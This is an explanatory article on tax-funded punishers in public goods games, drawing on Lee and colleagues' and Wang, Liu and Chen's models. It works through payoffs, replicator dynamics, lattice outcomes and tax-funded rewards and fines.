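# Tax-paid outside punishers in public goods games, compared with punishers paid from fines

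## What problem is a tax-paid punisher meant to solve?

A public goods game is a simple model that economists, biologists and physicists use to study cooperation. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pool. The pool then grows by a fixed multiple, and every member receives an equal share, including those who paid nothing. The group does best when everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping their own money. People who share irrigation systems, inshore fisheries or mountain pastures face roughly this problem.

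Fines can make free-riding unprofitable, but watching the group and imposing them is costly. In most models the punishers are contributors who bear this cost themselves. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2021), in *Mercenary punishment in structured populations*, study a different arrangement, which they credit to Wang, Liu and Chen. Specialised punishers put nothing into the common pool, fine free-riders, and are paid from a uniform tax on everyone. The case for this tax rests on a weakness in the older arrangements, which simple arithmetic can show.

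### A group of five

Suppose five players can each contribute 1 or nothing to a pool, which is multiplied by a synergy factor r and shared equally. If r is 3, a contribution of 1 becomes 3, and each player receives a fifth of that, or 0.6. The contributor therefore loses a net 0.4, whatever the other four do.

Cooperators contribute to the pool and defectors don't. If all five players cooperate, the pool comes to 15 and each player receives 3, or 2 after subtracting the contribution. If all five defect, everyone gets 0. With four cooperators and one defector, the pool is 12 and each share is 2.4. The defector keeps the full 2.4, while each cooperator is left with 1.4 after contributing. A lone cooperator among four defectors loses 0.4.

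In general, each unit contributed returns r divided by the group size to its giver, so there is a dilemma whenever r is smaller than the group size. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) uses a harsher version of the game, in which each contribution is shared among the other players only and the giver gets none of it back.

Real people contribute more than this logic suggests, at least at first. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017), the average contribution in a single round is typically about half of what players have, with many giving everything and many giving nothing. Contributions then fall as the game repeats. Many players are willing to contribute if others do, but they cannot withhold the benefit from defectors alone, so they stop contributing.

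### How a strategy spreads

Most of the theory does without clever players. People copy whoever is earning more, and the modeller works out which strategies take over.

For a very large, well-mixed population, in which groups form at random and anyone can meet anyone, the standard tool is a set of equations called replicator dynamics. A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less:

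dx/dt = x (P − P̄)

Here x is the strategy's share of the population, P is its average payoff, and P̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. In the game above, a cooperator always expects to earn 0.4 less than a defector. If f is the share of cooperators, the equation becomes df/dt = −0.4 f (1 − f). This is negative for any mix of the two strategies, so the share of cooperators falls toward zero.

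In a structured population, players deal only with fixed neighbours. The usual model is a square lattice, a grid whose opposite edges join up. Each player forms a group with the four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on those neighbours, so everyone plays in five groups and adds up the payoffs. A computer program then repeatedly picks a player and a neighbour at random and compares their totals. The player copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

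1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K])

where K measures how noisy the choice is. At K = 0.5, the value that Lee and colleagues use, a player copies a neighbour who earns 1 more about 88% of the time, a neighbour who earns the same half the time, and a neighbour who earns 1 less about 12% of the time.

Cooperators can do better on a lattice than in a well-mixed population because they form compact clusters in which they mostly meet each other. Perc and colleagues report that cooperators on a lattice survive without punishment when r is above 3.74, compared with 5 for groups of five that form at random. At r = 3 they die out in both settings. That makes 3 a useful value for testing punishment, since any cooperation that survives must be due at least partly to the punishers.

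A strategy is stable against invasion if, once everybody uses it, a few players who try something else do worse and disappear. In the group of five, universal defection is stable because a lone cooperator loses 0.4, but universal cooperation isn't, because a lone defector earns 2.4 while everyone else earns 1.4. Stability is harder to test on a lattice, because a few newcomers may fail where a large patch would succeed. Perc and colleagues recommend letting each candidate outcome settle in its own part of the lattice, then removing the barrier between them and watching which way the border moves.

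### Punishers who pay their own way

In peer punishment, individual players see who has defected and fine them at their own expense. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) uses the same group of five with r = 3. Each punisher takes 1 from each defector and pays 0.3 to do it. Suppose the group has three punishers, who also contribute, one cooperator, who contributes but never punishes, and one defector. Each player receives 2.4 from the pool. The defector loses 3 in fines and ends at −0.6, so the fines make defecting worse than contributing. The punishers each end at 1.1, and the cooperator ends at 1.4, the best result in the group.

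That cooperator is a second-order free-rider, someone who benefits from punishment but leaves its cost to others. If players copy whoever is more successful, they will copy the cooperator, and punishers will dwindle. With these fines in a large, well-mixed population, defection becomes profitable again once fewer than one player in ten is a punisher, because a defector's expected fine is then below the 0.4 saved by not contributing.

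Peer punishment can fail even after it has eliminated defectors. With nobody left to punish, peer punishers earn the same as cooperators who don't punish, so the number of non-punishers can rise by chance until defectors are able to return. Hauert and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which everyone had to play, and defectors took over in the long run even when the population began with only punishers.

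Pool punishment is closer to paying for a police force. Players who want defectors punished pay into a fund before the game starts, and the fund covers the punishment. Sigmund and colleagues set this payment at 0.7 in their simulations. If all five players contribute to the common pool and pay into the fund, each is left with 1.3. A player who contributes to the common pool but skips the fund is left with 2. This difference remains even when there is no one to punish, because the fund has to be paid for either way.

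Despite that expense, pool punishment has the advantage that anyone who hasn't paid into the fund is easy to identify. Under peer punishment, punishers and cooperators who don't punish look the same when nobody defects. Sigmund and colleagues found that pool punishers came to dominate if the fund also fined players who hadn't paid for it, and that little cooperation survived if it didn't. The pool punishers' dominance also required that players could decline to take part in the game.

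The problem is older than these models. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing free riders*, trace the idea of a "second-order public good dilemma" to Oliver's work of 1980. According to Sigmund and colleagues, Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, was the first to add punishment to a public goods game. It used a pool, with players choosing whether to pay for punishment before they chose whether to contribute. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that any norm, cooperative or not, can hold if it includes a rule to punish everyone who deviates from it. But it is hard to get players to follow such a rule. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, point out that punishing the non-punishers only pushes the problem back a step, since someone must then punish those who fail to do that.

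Their own solution relies on people's tendency to copy common behaviour. Each further level of punishment is used less often and so costs less, and at some level even a weak tendency to conform outweighs what people save by not punishing. Hauert and colleagues instead let players opt out of the game for a safe income. When many opt out, groups become small. In a group of two with r = 3, each unit contributed returns 1.5 units to the contributor, so the dilemma disappears for a while and punishers can become established.

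Another proposal, from *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), is to share the duty by lot. A random fraction of the cooperators in each group become its punishers and split the cost. In a well-mixed population, this makes full cooperation stable if the fine and the chance of selection are high enough, but a population that starts with half cooperators still ends up defecting. The lottery also has to be binding. When Chen and colleagues had players on a lattice keep their roles until they imitated someone else, defectors beat both cooperators and punishers.

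### Four possible payers

In all of these schemes, punishers or volunteers pay for the punishment. Every player could pay for it instead through a tax, or the defectors could through their fines.

| Who pays for punishment | When they pay | What a player can still leave to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The punisher | After each offence | Punishing |
| Volunteers who fund an institution | In advance | Funding the institution |
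| Every player, through a tax | In every game | Contributing to the common pool, at the risk of a fine |
| The punished, through fines | After each offence | Contributing to the common pool, at the risk of a fine |

As the table shows, defectors, cooperators and punishers all pay the same tax, so a cooperator can no longer gain an advantage by refusing to pay for punishment. This result depends on Lee and colleagues' assumption that punishers can collect from everyone, including defectors who would rather not pay. Henrich and Boyd had already objected to explanations that rely on a state or other outside body to punish, because these move the cost of punishment out of the problem without explaining it. The tax model answers part of that objection, since its punishers belong to the population, their costs reduce their payoffs, and they disappear if they earn too little. It does not explain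 where their power to tax comes from.

Taxation may also depend on volunteers. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran observe that a state which taxes and punishes stays accountable only if enough citizens make the effort to engage with it. Each citizen can leave that effort to others. In their experiment, people stayed highly engaged when the cost of engaging was low relative to the benefits of the public good, which suggests that this free-riding is manageable in some conditions, though it doesn't disappear.

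When fines fund punishment, cooperators pay nothing toward it, so they have no payment to avoid. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, model a version in which punishers pay to punish defectors and then recover from them the losses those defectors caused them. The worry is that these punishers receive this money only while there are defectors to collect it from.

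Who pays the punisher is a separate question from whether the punisher also contributes, although the two are often linked. Li and colleagues' punishers contribute, as do those in the standard peer and pool models. Lee and colleagues' punishers don't, even when the tax is set to zero and they have to cover their own costs. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) calls punishing without contributing "pure punishment" to distinguish it from altruistic punishment. By contrast, *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (2023) keeps the tax in a model where players face the dilemmas of both contributing and punishing.

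Models conventionally assume that punishers also contribute, but this may not be true of people. The 2019 review *Punishment* cites a one-shot public goods game in which free-riders punished as much as cooperators did.

Excusing punishers from contributing reduces the group's total earnings. In the group of five, five contributors earn 10 in total. If a punisher who doesn't contribute replaces one of them, the pool falls from 15 to 12. The four cooperators then earn 1.4 each and the punisher receives 2.4, for a total of 8. The group has lost 2 before anyone has paid any tax or the punisher has spent anything on keeping watch. The exemption also puts the punisher 1 ahead of each cooperator, so it is a wage in kind that the punisher receives on top of the tax.

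## How does the tax-funded model work when anyone can meet anyone?

Wang, Liu and Chen introduced tax-paid punishers in *Tax-based pure punishment and reward in the public goods game* (2021), using replicator dynamics in a well-mixed population. Lee and colleagues, who later moved the model onto a lattice, restate its payoffs and its main finding, which is that everyone ends up defecting unless there is a tax, in which case cooperators and punishers can coexist.

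The tax has this effect only by paying the punishers. It doesn't itself make contributing more attractive, because cooperators and defectors pay the same amount. The outcome therefore depends on how many punishers the tax attracts. If there are too few, they can't deter defectors, and if there are too many, hardly anyone is left to contribute.

### What each player earns

Consider one player in a group of N. Let N_C be the number of other cooperators in the group, N_P the number of other punishers, and c the size of a contribution. The payoffs are:

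Cooperator: rc(N_C + 1)/N − c − T

Defector: rcN_C/N − βN_P − T

Punisher: rcN_C/N − G_P + NT/(N_P + 1) − T

Each payoff starts with a share of the common pool. A cooperator's share includes a return on their own contribution, which accounts for the extra 1, but the cooperator also pays that contribution. A defector loses β to each punisher. A punisher pays a fixed cost G_P, regardless of the number of defectors in the group, and receives an equal share of the group's total tax, NT, which is divided among its N_P + 1 punishers.

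Suppose a group has three cooperators, one defector and one punisher, with r = 3, c = 1, T = 0.2, β = 0.2 and G_P = 0.7. The pool is 9, so each share is 1.8. Each cooperator ends with 0.6 and the defector with 1.4. The punisher collects the whole tax revenue of 1 and ends with 1.9. If one of the cooperators becomes a second punisher, the pool shrinks to 6 and the two punishers get 0.5 each from the tax. Each punisher then ends with 0.8, the defector with 0.6 and each remaining cooperator with 0.

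A defector loses the fine of 0.2, but nobody receives it, so punishers earn the same wage whether or not they find anyone to punish. In fine-funded punishment, the 0.2 would be income for the punisher.

The formulas also charge players the tax in groups with no punisher, where nobody receives it. This is odd, since Lee and colleagues justify the universal tax by the punishers' power to collect it. Taxing these groups makes little difference once punishers are common, but it helps the first punishers get started.

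### The tax cancels out

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of other players on average. If z is the punishers' share of the population, a player can expect to meet (N − 1)z of them in a group. Subtracting the defector's average payoff from the cooperator's gives

β(N − 1)z − c(1 − r/N)

The first part is the fine a defector can expect, and the second is what a player saves by not contributing. With r = 3 and five players, that saving is 0.4, as before. The tax T doesn't appear, so raising it tenfold wouldn't change the choice between contributing and defecting unless it also changed the number of punishers.

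The same comparison helps explain why everyone defects without a tax. Like defectors, punishers save 0.4 by not contributing, but they also pay G_P. Without a tax, punishers always earn less than cooperators if G_P is above 0.4. Punishers then decline relative to cooperators until there are too few to deter defectors, and defectors take over.

A lower G_P complicates Wang, Liu and Chen's finding. If G_P is below 0.4 and the fine is large enough, the payoff formulas allow a second outcome without a tax, in which a population that starts with enough punishers ends up with only punishers. This isn't much of an improvement, because nobody contributes and every player loses G_P by monitoring other punishers.

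### How the first punisher gets in

Imagine a population of defectors in which one player becomes a punisher. There is no common pool to share, so the punisher's only income is the tax. The punisher collects NT, pays T and bears G_P. Defectors in other groups have no punisher to fear, but they still pay T. The newcomer therefore earns more than they do if

NT > G_P

With five players and a tax of 0.2, a punisher can enter as long as watching the group costs less than 1. This condition doesn't depend on the fine, because hardly any defectors meet a punisher when punishers are very rare.

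Taxing groups without punishers makes it easier for a punisher to enter. If players paid the tax only in groups with a punisher, most defectors would keep their 0.2, and the punisher would have to beat a payoff of 0 instead of −0.2. The condition would become (N − 1)T > G_P, and the highest cost at which a punisher could enter would fall from 1 to 0.8.

The condition also shows how a tax avoids one difficulty of peer punishment. A lone peer punisher among defectors must pay to fine all of them. A lone tax-paid punisher receives all of the group's tax revenue, and so earns more than if there were other punishers to share it with.

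### Why punishers don't always take over

As punishers multiply, they have to share the revenue. A group contains at least one punisher with probability 1 − (1 − z)^N, and only then does anyone receive the tax. The average amount paid out per group is therefore NT[1 − (1 − z)^N]. Since the average group has Nz punishers, each can expect a wage of

w(z) = T[1 − (1 − z)^N] / z

This wage is near NT when punishers are rare. It falls to T when everyone is a punisher, so each player gets their own tax back.

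A punisher earns more than a cooperator when

w(z) + c(1 − r/N) > G_P

The left side is the punisher's full compensation, the wage plus the 0.4 saved by not contributing. When punishers are few, the wage is high and punishing earns more than cooperating, so more people punish. The wage falls as punishers become more common, and the two strategies earn the same when w(z) equals G_P − c(1 − r/N). Beyond that point, cooperators earn more and the population moves back.

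A balance exists only if the required wage lies between T and NT. With a tax of 0.2, G_P must therefore be between 0.6 and 1.4. Below 0.6, even the smallest possible wage makes punishing more profitable than contributing, so punishers displace all the cooperators. Above 1.4, even a lone punisher among cooperators can't cover the cost.

There is a useful approximation for the size of the punishing force. When punishers are common, nearly every group has one, and almost all the revenue reaches them. Their share of the population is then about T divided by the required wage, or

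z ≈ T / [G_P − c(1 − r/N)]

The tax works much like a fixed payroll, so if the wage needed to keep someone in the job doubles, the tax supports half as many punishers.

### How many punishers keep defectors out

Cooperators and punishers may balance each other and still be unable to keep out defectors. For that, a defector's expected fine must exceed what the defector saves by not contributing:

β(N − 1)z > c(1 − r/N)

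With β = 0.2 and five players, the expected fine is 0.8z and the saving is 0.4, so punishers must make up more than half of the population. This share is very large because the fine and the groups are small. A defector meets only four other players and loses 0.2 to each punisher among them.

At the balance between cooperators and punishers, a higher punisher cost, G_P, means fewer punishers. Punishers must make up at least half of the population to keep defectors out, so G_P can rise only until their share falls to half. At that share the wage is 0.39, and adding the 0.4 that punishers save by not contributing gives a maximum G_P of about 0.79.

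### A worked example

The figures in this example were calculated for this reference from the payoff formulas, with N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, T = 0.2 and β = 0.2. The calculations start with at least a few players of each kind in the population.

| Punishment cost (G_P) | Who remains | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | Punishers only | −0.50 |
| 0.65 | 80% punishers, 20% cooperators | −0.12 |
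| 0.70 | 66% punishers, 34% cooperators | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 56% punishers, 44% cooperators | 0.45 |
| 0.78 | 51% punishers, 49% cooperators | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 10% punishers, 90% defectors | −0.28 |
| 1.10 | Defectors only | −0.20 |

Cooperators and punishers coexist without defectors when G_P is between about 0.60 and 0.79. At 0.70, about two thirds of the population are punishers, and both they and the cooperators earn about 0.21. The tax sustains cooperation, but these payoffs are nearly nine tenths lower than the 2 everyone would earn under full cooperation with no tax and no punishers.

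Tax-funded punishment can even leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. A population of defectors with no tax earns 0. When G_P is between 0.60 and about 0.67, cooperators survive and defectors die out, yet the average payoff is negative, so the number of surviving cooperators alone is a misleading measure of success.

The population's average payoff also falls sharply before it rises on the way to coexistence. If G_P is 0.70 and the population starts with almost nothing but defectors, punishers earn more than defectors at every stage, so they spread first. Cooperators decline relative to defectors until punishers make up more than half the population, and then begin to recover. If there are still hardly any cooperators when punishers and defectors are equally common, the average payoff is about −0.56.

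The outcome changes abruptly once the cost exceeds 0.79. At 0.80, the balance between cooperators and punishers leaves slightly too few punishers to keep defectors out. Defectors return and displace the cooperators, and the population settles at 28% punishers and 72% defectors. The average payoff falls from 0.57 at a cost of 0.78 to −0.42. Nobody contributes to the pool, and the remaining punishers' only income is taxes from defectors and other punishers. This mix lasts until G_P reaches 1, when punishers can no longer cover their costs and only defectors are left.

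Just below the upper limit, between about 0.78 and 0.79, the outcome also depends on the starting mix of strategies. A population that starts with plenty of cooperators and punishers can keep defectors out, but one that starts with mostly defectors can get stuck with a mixture of defectors and punishers.

### Why a costlier punisher can mean a richer population

As the cost of punishing, G_P, rises from 0.60 to 0.79, the population gets richer, even though G_P is pure waste in the model. The higher cost makes punishing less attractive, so some punishers become cooperators, and each additional contribution of 1 adds 3 to the pool.

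When G_P rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the wage needed to keep a punisher in the job rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The tax revenue supports fewer punishers at this wage, so their share falls from 66% to 56%. Spending on punishment drops from 0.46 to 0.42 per person, because the number of punishers falls faster than the cost of each one rises. The net gain from contributions rises from 0.67 to 0.88.

The underlying problem is that the population has more punishers than it needs. Half would be enough to keep defectors out, but people choose the role according to what it pays, and nothing in the model limits how many can take it. A higher punishment cost incidentally removes some of the excess. Lee and colleagues also find the highest average payoff at an intermediate punishment cost on a lattice.

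A smaller tax would correct the overstaffing more directly. With G_P at 0.70 and the fine at 0.2, cooperators and punishers can keep defectors out at any tax from about 0.155 to 0.30, and the average payoff is higher toward the bottom of this range. At a tax of 0.30 or more, the wage is so high that everyone becomes a punisher and loses 0.70. Below about 0.155, there are too few punishers to protect the cooperators. Between about 0.155 and 0.17, the result again depends on the population's initial mix of strategies.

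The safest tax is therefore higher than the most productive one. If a community sets the tax just high enough to keep defectors out, cooperation collapses if the tax turns out slightly too low or the cost of watching slightly too high. A higher tax gives more protection, but it draws more people away from contributing.

### A larger fine lets fewer punishers suffice

Doubling the fine to 0.4 halves the share of punishers needed to keep defectors out, from 50% of the population to 25%. Cooperation can then survive with costlier punishers, as the upper limit on G_P rises from about 0.79 to about 1.01. At a cost of 0.95, 30% of the population are punishers and the average payoff is 1.07, about five times that in the original example.

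The larger fine means fewer punishers are needed, but it doesn't reduce their number on its own. Once defectors have gone, nobody pays a fine, and the balance between cooperators and punishers depends only on wages and costs. With G_P at 0.70 and the tax at 0.2, punishers make up two thirds of the population whether the fine is 0.2 or 0.4.

A community could then cut the tax. With a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.70, lowering the tax from 0.20 to 0.15 reduces the punishers' share from 66% to 48% and raises the average payoff from 0.21 to 0.70. With the smaller fine, the same tax cut would have allowed defectors to return.

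For the first punisher to succeed among defectors, NT must still exceed G_P, so a tax of 0.2 can't bring punishers into a population of defectors if G_P is above 1. When G_P is between 1.00 and 1.01, a population that already has enough cooperators and punishers can keep defectors out, but a population of defectors can't reach that state.

Large fines look very favourable in the model because punishers never fine cooperators by mistake, and nobody pays a fine when the threat of it is enough to deter defection. If punishers sometimes fined the wrong person, cooperators would also pay some of the larger fines, and large fines would look less favourable.

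A more productive pool would also help. If r were 4, not contributing would save only 0.2, so punishing would be less attractive and deterrence would need fewer punishers. With the original tax and fine and a cost of 0.70, punishers would make up 36% of the population. The average payoff would be 1.66, more than half of the 3 that full cooperation would produce. At r = 3, the population gets only about a tenth of the full-cooperation payoff. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* reports that in a related well-mixed model, whose punishers may also contribute, contributors replace non-contributors once r passes a critical value.

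### Spending the tax on rewards

A tax can pay for rewards as well as punishment, and the title of Wang, Liu and Chen's paper covers both. In the simplest version, which needs no specialists, the group collects the tax and divides it equally among its cooperators, so each receives more when there are fewer of them.

*Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (2019) gives replicator equations for an institution that spends a fixed budget in this way. If the tax supplies the budget and x is the cooperators' share of the population, cooperators increase when

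T[1 − (1 − x)^N] / x > c(1 − r/N)

The left side has the same form as the punishers' wage, with cooperators now sharing the money. If the institution instead spends the budget on fines, with each unit of revenue imposing a unit of loss on defectors, cooperators increase when

T(1 − x^N) / (1 − x) > c(1 − r/N)

In a group of five with r = 3 and a tax of 0.2, a lone cooperator would receive a reward of 1, more than the 0.4 it loses by contributing, so cooperators can always spread when they are rare. As they multiply, the reward shrinks, and their share stops growing at about 48%. The average payoff is then about 0.95.

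Punishment works the other way round. A lone defector in a group would be fined 1, so nobody gains by defecting when everyone else cooperates. When everyone defects, the fines are shared among so many players that each loses only 0.2, which is less than the cost of contributing. If more than about 52% of the population cooperate at first, everyone ends up cooperating and earns 1.8 after tax; otherwise, everyone ends up defecting.

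This difference matters only when the tax is between 0.08 and 0.4. In that range, rewards produce a mixture of cooperators and defectors, while fines produce either full cooperation or none. Below 0.08, neither rewards nor fines can sustain any cooperation. Above 0.4, both lead to full cooperation from any start that includes some cooperators.

Both schemes can do better than tax-paid punishers at the same tax. With tax-paid punishers, the population's average payoff is 0.21 when G_P is 0.70. Much of the difference arises because the equations assume that the institution identifies cooperators and defectors at no cost, and that no one stops contributing to work for it. In practice, someone would have to do that work, and the tax-paid punisher is one way to include them in the model.

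Paying specialists also has an advantage over spending the tax directly on fines. At a tax of 0.2, the institution without specialists can't establish cooperation unless about half the population already cooperates. Tax-paid punishers can start from very small numbers because their wages are highest when they are rare, so they can build up a deterrent before there are many cooperators.

Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of tax-based strong altruistic reward and punishment*, find that rewards produce more cooperation than punishment in another tax-funded public goods game. But in the simpler equations above, rewards do better when few people cooperate at the start, and punishment does better when most do.

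### When the common resource can run out

*The paradigm of tax-reward and tax-punishment strategies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies tax-funded rewards and fines to a resource that grows back over time, such as a fishery or a pasture, rather than to a common pool that starts afresh every round. The model, by a different team from Wang, Liu and Chen, has no paid punishers. All the revenue goes directly into rewards for cooperators or penalties for defectors, as in the unstaffed institution above.

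Here, cooperation means taking no more than a quota. Let y be the current amount of the resource and R its maximum. Each of N users may take b·y/R, so the quota shrinks as the resource does. Defectors exceed the quota by a fraction α. Everyone pays the tax T.

The resource grows at its natural rate g, more slowly as it nears its maximum, and loses whatever people take:

dy/dt = gy(1 − y/R) − N(by/R)[1 + α(1 − x)]

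where x is again the share of cooperators. The incentive conditions are the same as those for the unstaffed institution, except that αby/R, the extra amount a defector takes, replaces the fixed cost of contributing. The temptation to defect therefore depends on the state of the resource. When there is plenty of it, breaking the rules brings a large gain. When it is nearly exhausted, there is little extra to take.

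In most of their examples, Wang and colleagues use 1,000 users, a maximum resource of 1,000, b = 0.5 and α = 0.5. With these values, a population of cooperators takes half of the current resource per unit of time, and a population of defectors takes three quarters. Growth is slow if its rate is below one half, moderate if it is between one half and three quarters, and fast if it is above three quarters.

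| Natural growth rate | Tax spent on rewards | Tax spent on punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow (below 0.5) | All cooperate, but the resource runs out | All cooperate, but the resource runs out |
| Moderate (0.5 to 0.75) | All cooperate if the tax is high, and some do if it is low | All or some cooperate, depending on the start |
| Fast (above 0.75) | All, some or none cooperate, depending on the tax | All or none may cooperate, depending on the start |

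When the resource grows slowly, it isn't saved even if everyone obeys the quota, because the quota is too high. Rewards and fines can make people follow the quota, but they don't lower it. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should avoid exploiting such resources. Lowering the quota would be another solution, since the boundary between slow and moderate growth depends on b.

With moderate growth, the size of the tax determines how well rewards work. At g = 0.6, full cooperation holds the resource at a sixth of its maximum. Defecting then brings an extra 0.042, so a tax above 0.042 makes everyone cooperate. In Wang and colleagues' examples, a tax of 0.2 leads to full cooperation, while a tax of 0.02 leads to a mixture. Solving their equations for the lower tax gives 83% cooperators and a resource at about a tenth of its maximum.

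Fines can support full cooperation with a much smaller tax, because all the revenue goes toward punishing whoever defects. With 1,000 users and a tax of 0.004, a lone defector would face a fine of 4 for taking an extra 0.042. But according to the model's equations, the same tax can also leave the population stuck in a worse stable state, with 76% cooperators and the resource at about 7% of its maximum. In that state, many defectors split the fine, so each pays too little to be deterred.

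Fast growth protects the resource even when people break the rules. At g = 1, everyone defects if the tax for rewards is only 0.00002, yet the resource stays at a quarter of its maximum. A tax of 0.2 brings full cooperation and doubles the amount left. When the tax pays for fines and g is 0.9, a tax of 0.003 can lead to full cooperation, with the resource settling at 44% of its maximum, or to full defection, with the resource settling at 17%. Wang and colleagues also simulated individual users who copy more successful ones, and the simulations settled at the points their equations predicted.

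Sometimes the population never settles. In an example with ten users, a growth rate of 0.006 and a tax of 0.0001 spent on fines, the share of cooperators and the size of the resource keep rising and falling. Judging from the equations, this happens because defectors gain more than the fine when the resource is abundant, so they multiply and run it down. Once there is little left to take, the fine outweighs the gain, cooperators recover and the resource grows back, which makes defecting profitable again.

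## What changes when players deal only with their neighbours?

The calculations so far assume that groups form at random, but most people deal repeatedly with the same few neighbours, and a punisher can protect only the groups they belong to. Lee and colleagues therefore put the three strategies on a square lattice and kept Wang, Liu and Chen's payoffs. Punishers could now protect cooperators without any tax, and a tax of 0.2 now helped only when punishing was expensive.

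### Five games at once

Every player on the lattice belongs to five groups, so a cooperator contributes 5 in total and everyone pays the tax five times. At a tax of 0.2, each player pays 1 per round, a fifth of what a cooperator contributes.

Lee and colleagues kept the synergy factor at 3, below the 3.74 that cooperators need to survive unaided. They compared taxes of 0 and 0.2, varying the fine and the punishment cost for each. Their lattices ranged from 200 × 200 to 800 × 800 players. The simulations ran for 100,000 to a million steps, and in each step every player had on average one chance to change strategy. They report that changing the imitation noise moves the boundaries between outcomes but not their arrangement.

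| Tax | Fine | Who remains, from the lowest punishment cost to the highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4 | Punishers; punishers and cooperators; all three; defectors |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Punishers; punishers and defectors; defectors |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Punishers; punishers and cooperators; punishers and defectors; defectors |

### Punishers without a wage

An unpaid punisher bears the cost G_P but gets a share of the pool without having to contribute, so nearby cooperators support the punisher indirectly. This is why Lee and colleagues call the arrangement "mercenary" even when the tax is zero.

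To a cooperator, such a punisher is just another free-rider. With no defectors around, the contest between the two is an ordinary public goods game in which the free-rider has a running cost. Contributing costs 1 and punishing costs G_P, so the cooperator's extra outlay is 1 − G_P. That has the same effect as raising the synergy factor from 3 to

3 / (1 − G_P)

This expression reaches 3.74 when G_P is about 0.2. Below that value, punishers displace both cooperators and defectors until only punishers remain, with nobody contributing to the pool and each punisher losing G_P per game. Above it, cooperators and punishers can coexist. Lee and colleagues found this order of outcomes by simulation. The 0.2 figure comes from the payoff formulas and is approximate, because the rescaling also makes imitation slightly noisier.

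Someone still has to keep the defectors out, and unpaid punishers can do this more easily on a lattice because they can cluster. In a well-mixed population, a few unpaid punishers among many defectors all pay G_P, while their fines affect hardly any defectors.

With a fine of 0.4 and a punishment cost of 0.5, a defector on a straight border between a block of punishers and a block of defectors shares one group with four punishers and three groups with one punisher each. The defector therefore receives seven fines and loses 2.8 per round. A punisher on the border pays 0.5 in each of five groups, or 2.5 in total, so the punisher is slightly better off and the defector is more likely to copy the punisher than the other way round. A lone punisher surrounded by defectors also pays 2.5, but each neighbour shares only two groups with that punisher and loses just 0.8. Lone punishers therefore tend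 to disappear, while blocks of them can grow.

### Rock, paper, scissors

As punishing gets more expensive, cooperators do better against punishers. At G_P = 0.4, the expression above reaches 5, the size of the group, and contributing no longer costs more than punishing. Somewhat beyond that point, cooperators drive punishers out wherever the two meet. Defectors still beat cooperators because the synergy factor is low, and punishers still beat defectors because of the fines.

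Each strategy then beats one of the others and loses to the other, and all three survive. Lee and colleagues show this on a lattice with a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.5. Patches of each strategy move across the grid, and the borders between them form rotating spirals. Each spot passes from cooperators to defectors to punishers and back to cooperators, but on a large enough lattice each strategy's total share stays steady.

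The cycle ends when punishers can no longer beat defectors. On a straight border, at a cost of 0.6, the punisher spends 3 while the defector still loses 2.8. Real borders are ragged and imitation is noisy, so this calculation only roughly predicts the cost at which the cycle ends. Once the punishers are gone, the cooperators are left with only defectors and die out too.

On the lattice, an untaxed population settles into a mixture that includes cooperators over a range of costs, sometimes with defectors and sometimes without. It never did so in the well-mixed model.

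### What a tax of 0.2 does

The tax gives punishers a wage on top of their exemption. As a result, they take over the population across most of the range of costs and fines that Lee and colleagues tested, and no one is left to contribute.

Paying punishers from tax raises the lowest punishment cost at which cooperators can survive from about 0.2 to at least 0.4, because even a punisher who has only punishers for neighbours gets 0.2 back per game. At a cost of 0.3, for instance, cooperators can survive against unpaid punishers but not against paid ones. The tax then replaces a mixed population that produces something with one made up only of punishers, who each lose 0.3 per game.

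The tax helps more when punishing costs more. Without it, defectors take over much of the parameter range even when fines are large, because punishers can't cover their costs. The tax lets punishers survive at these higher costs and considerably shrinks the region where only defectors remain.

The three-way cycle disappears as well. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because defectors suffer most from the tax. Another possible reason is that, under the wage formula, punishers earn more when they become rare because each shares the revenue with fewer others. Cooperators can then no longer drive them out, a step the cycle requires. The cycle doesn't disappear in every tax-funded model. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, in which punishers may also contribute, still finds rotating spirals at a tax of 0.2 when punishing costs 1.

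### Police and criminals, and nobody else

At a fine of 0.1, the tax never leads to cooperation. As the cost rises, defectors gradually replace punishers. At intermediate costs, both survive without any cooperators, which Lee and colleagues describe as criminals coexisting with the police.

The payoffs show how the mixture holds together. Suppose the punishment cost is 0.8.

| Situation | Punisher's total | Neighbouring defector's total |
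| --- | --- | --- |
| One punisher among defectors | 0 | −1.2 |
| One defector among punishers | −3.9 | −3 |

A lone punisher collects all the tax revenue from five groups, which exactly covers its own tax and the cost of watching. When punishers crowd together, each gets little more than its own tax back, and a defector who pays 20 small fines still earns more than they do. Each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare, so neither can eliminate the other.

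Lee and colleagues explain the loss of cooperators differently, arguing that the tax weakens cooperators more than defectors, who have no other duties. But both pay the same tax, so it cancels out when their payoffs are compared, as in the well-mixed model. The tax instead allows punishers to survive after the last cooperator has gone, so if the fine is too small to protect cooperators, it ends up supporting punishers who have no one left to protect. This outcome doesn't require the lattice either, since with the same tax and fine the well-mixed payoffs also allow punishers to live off defectors when the cost is between about 0.6 and 1.

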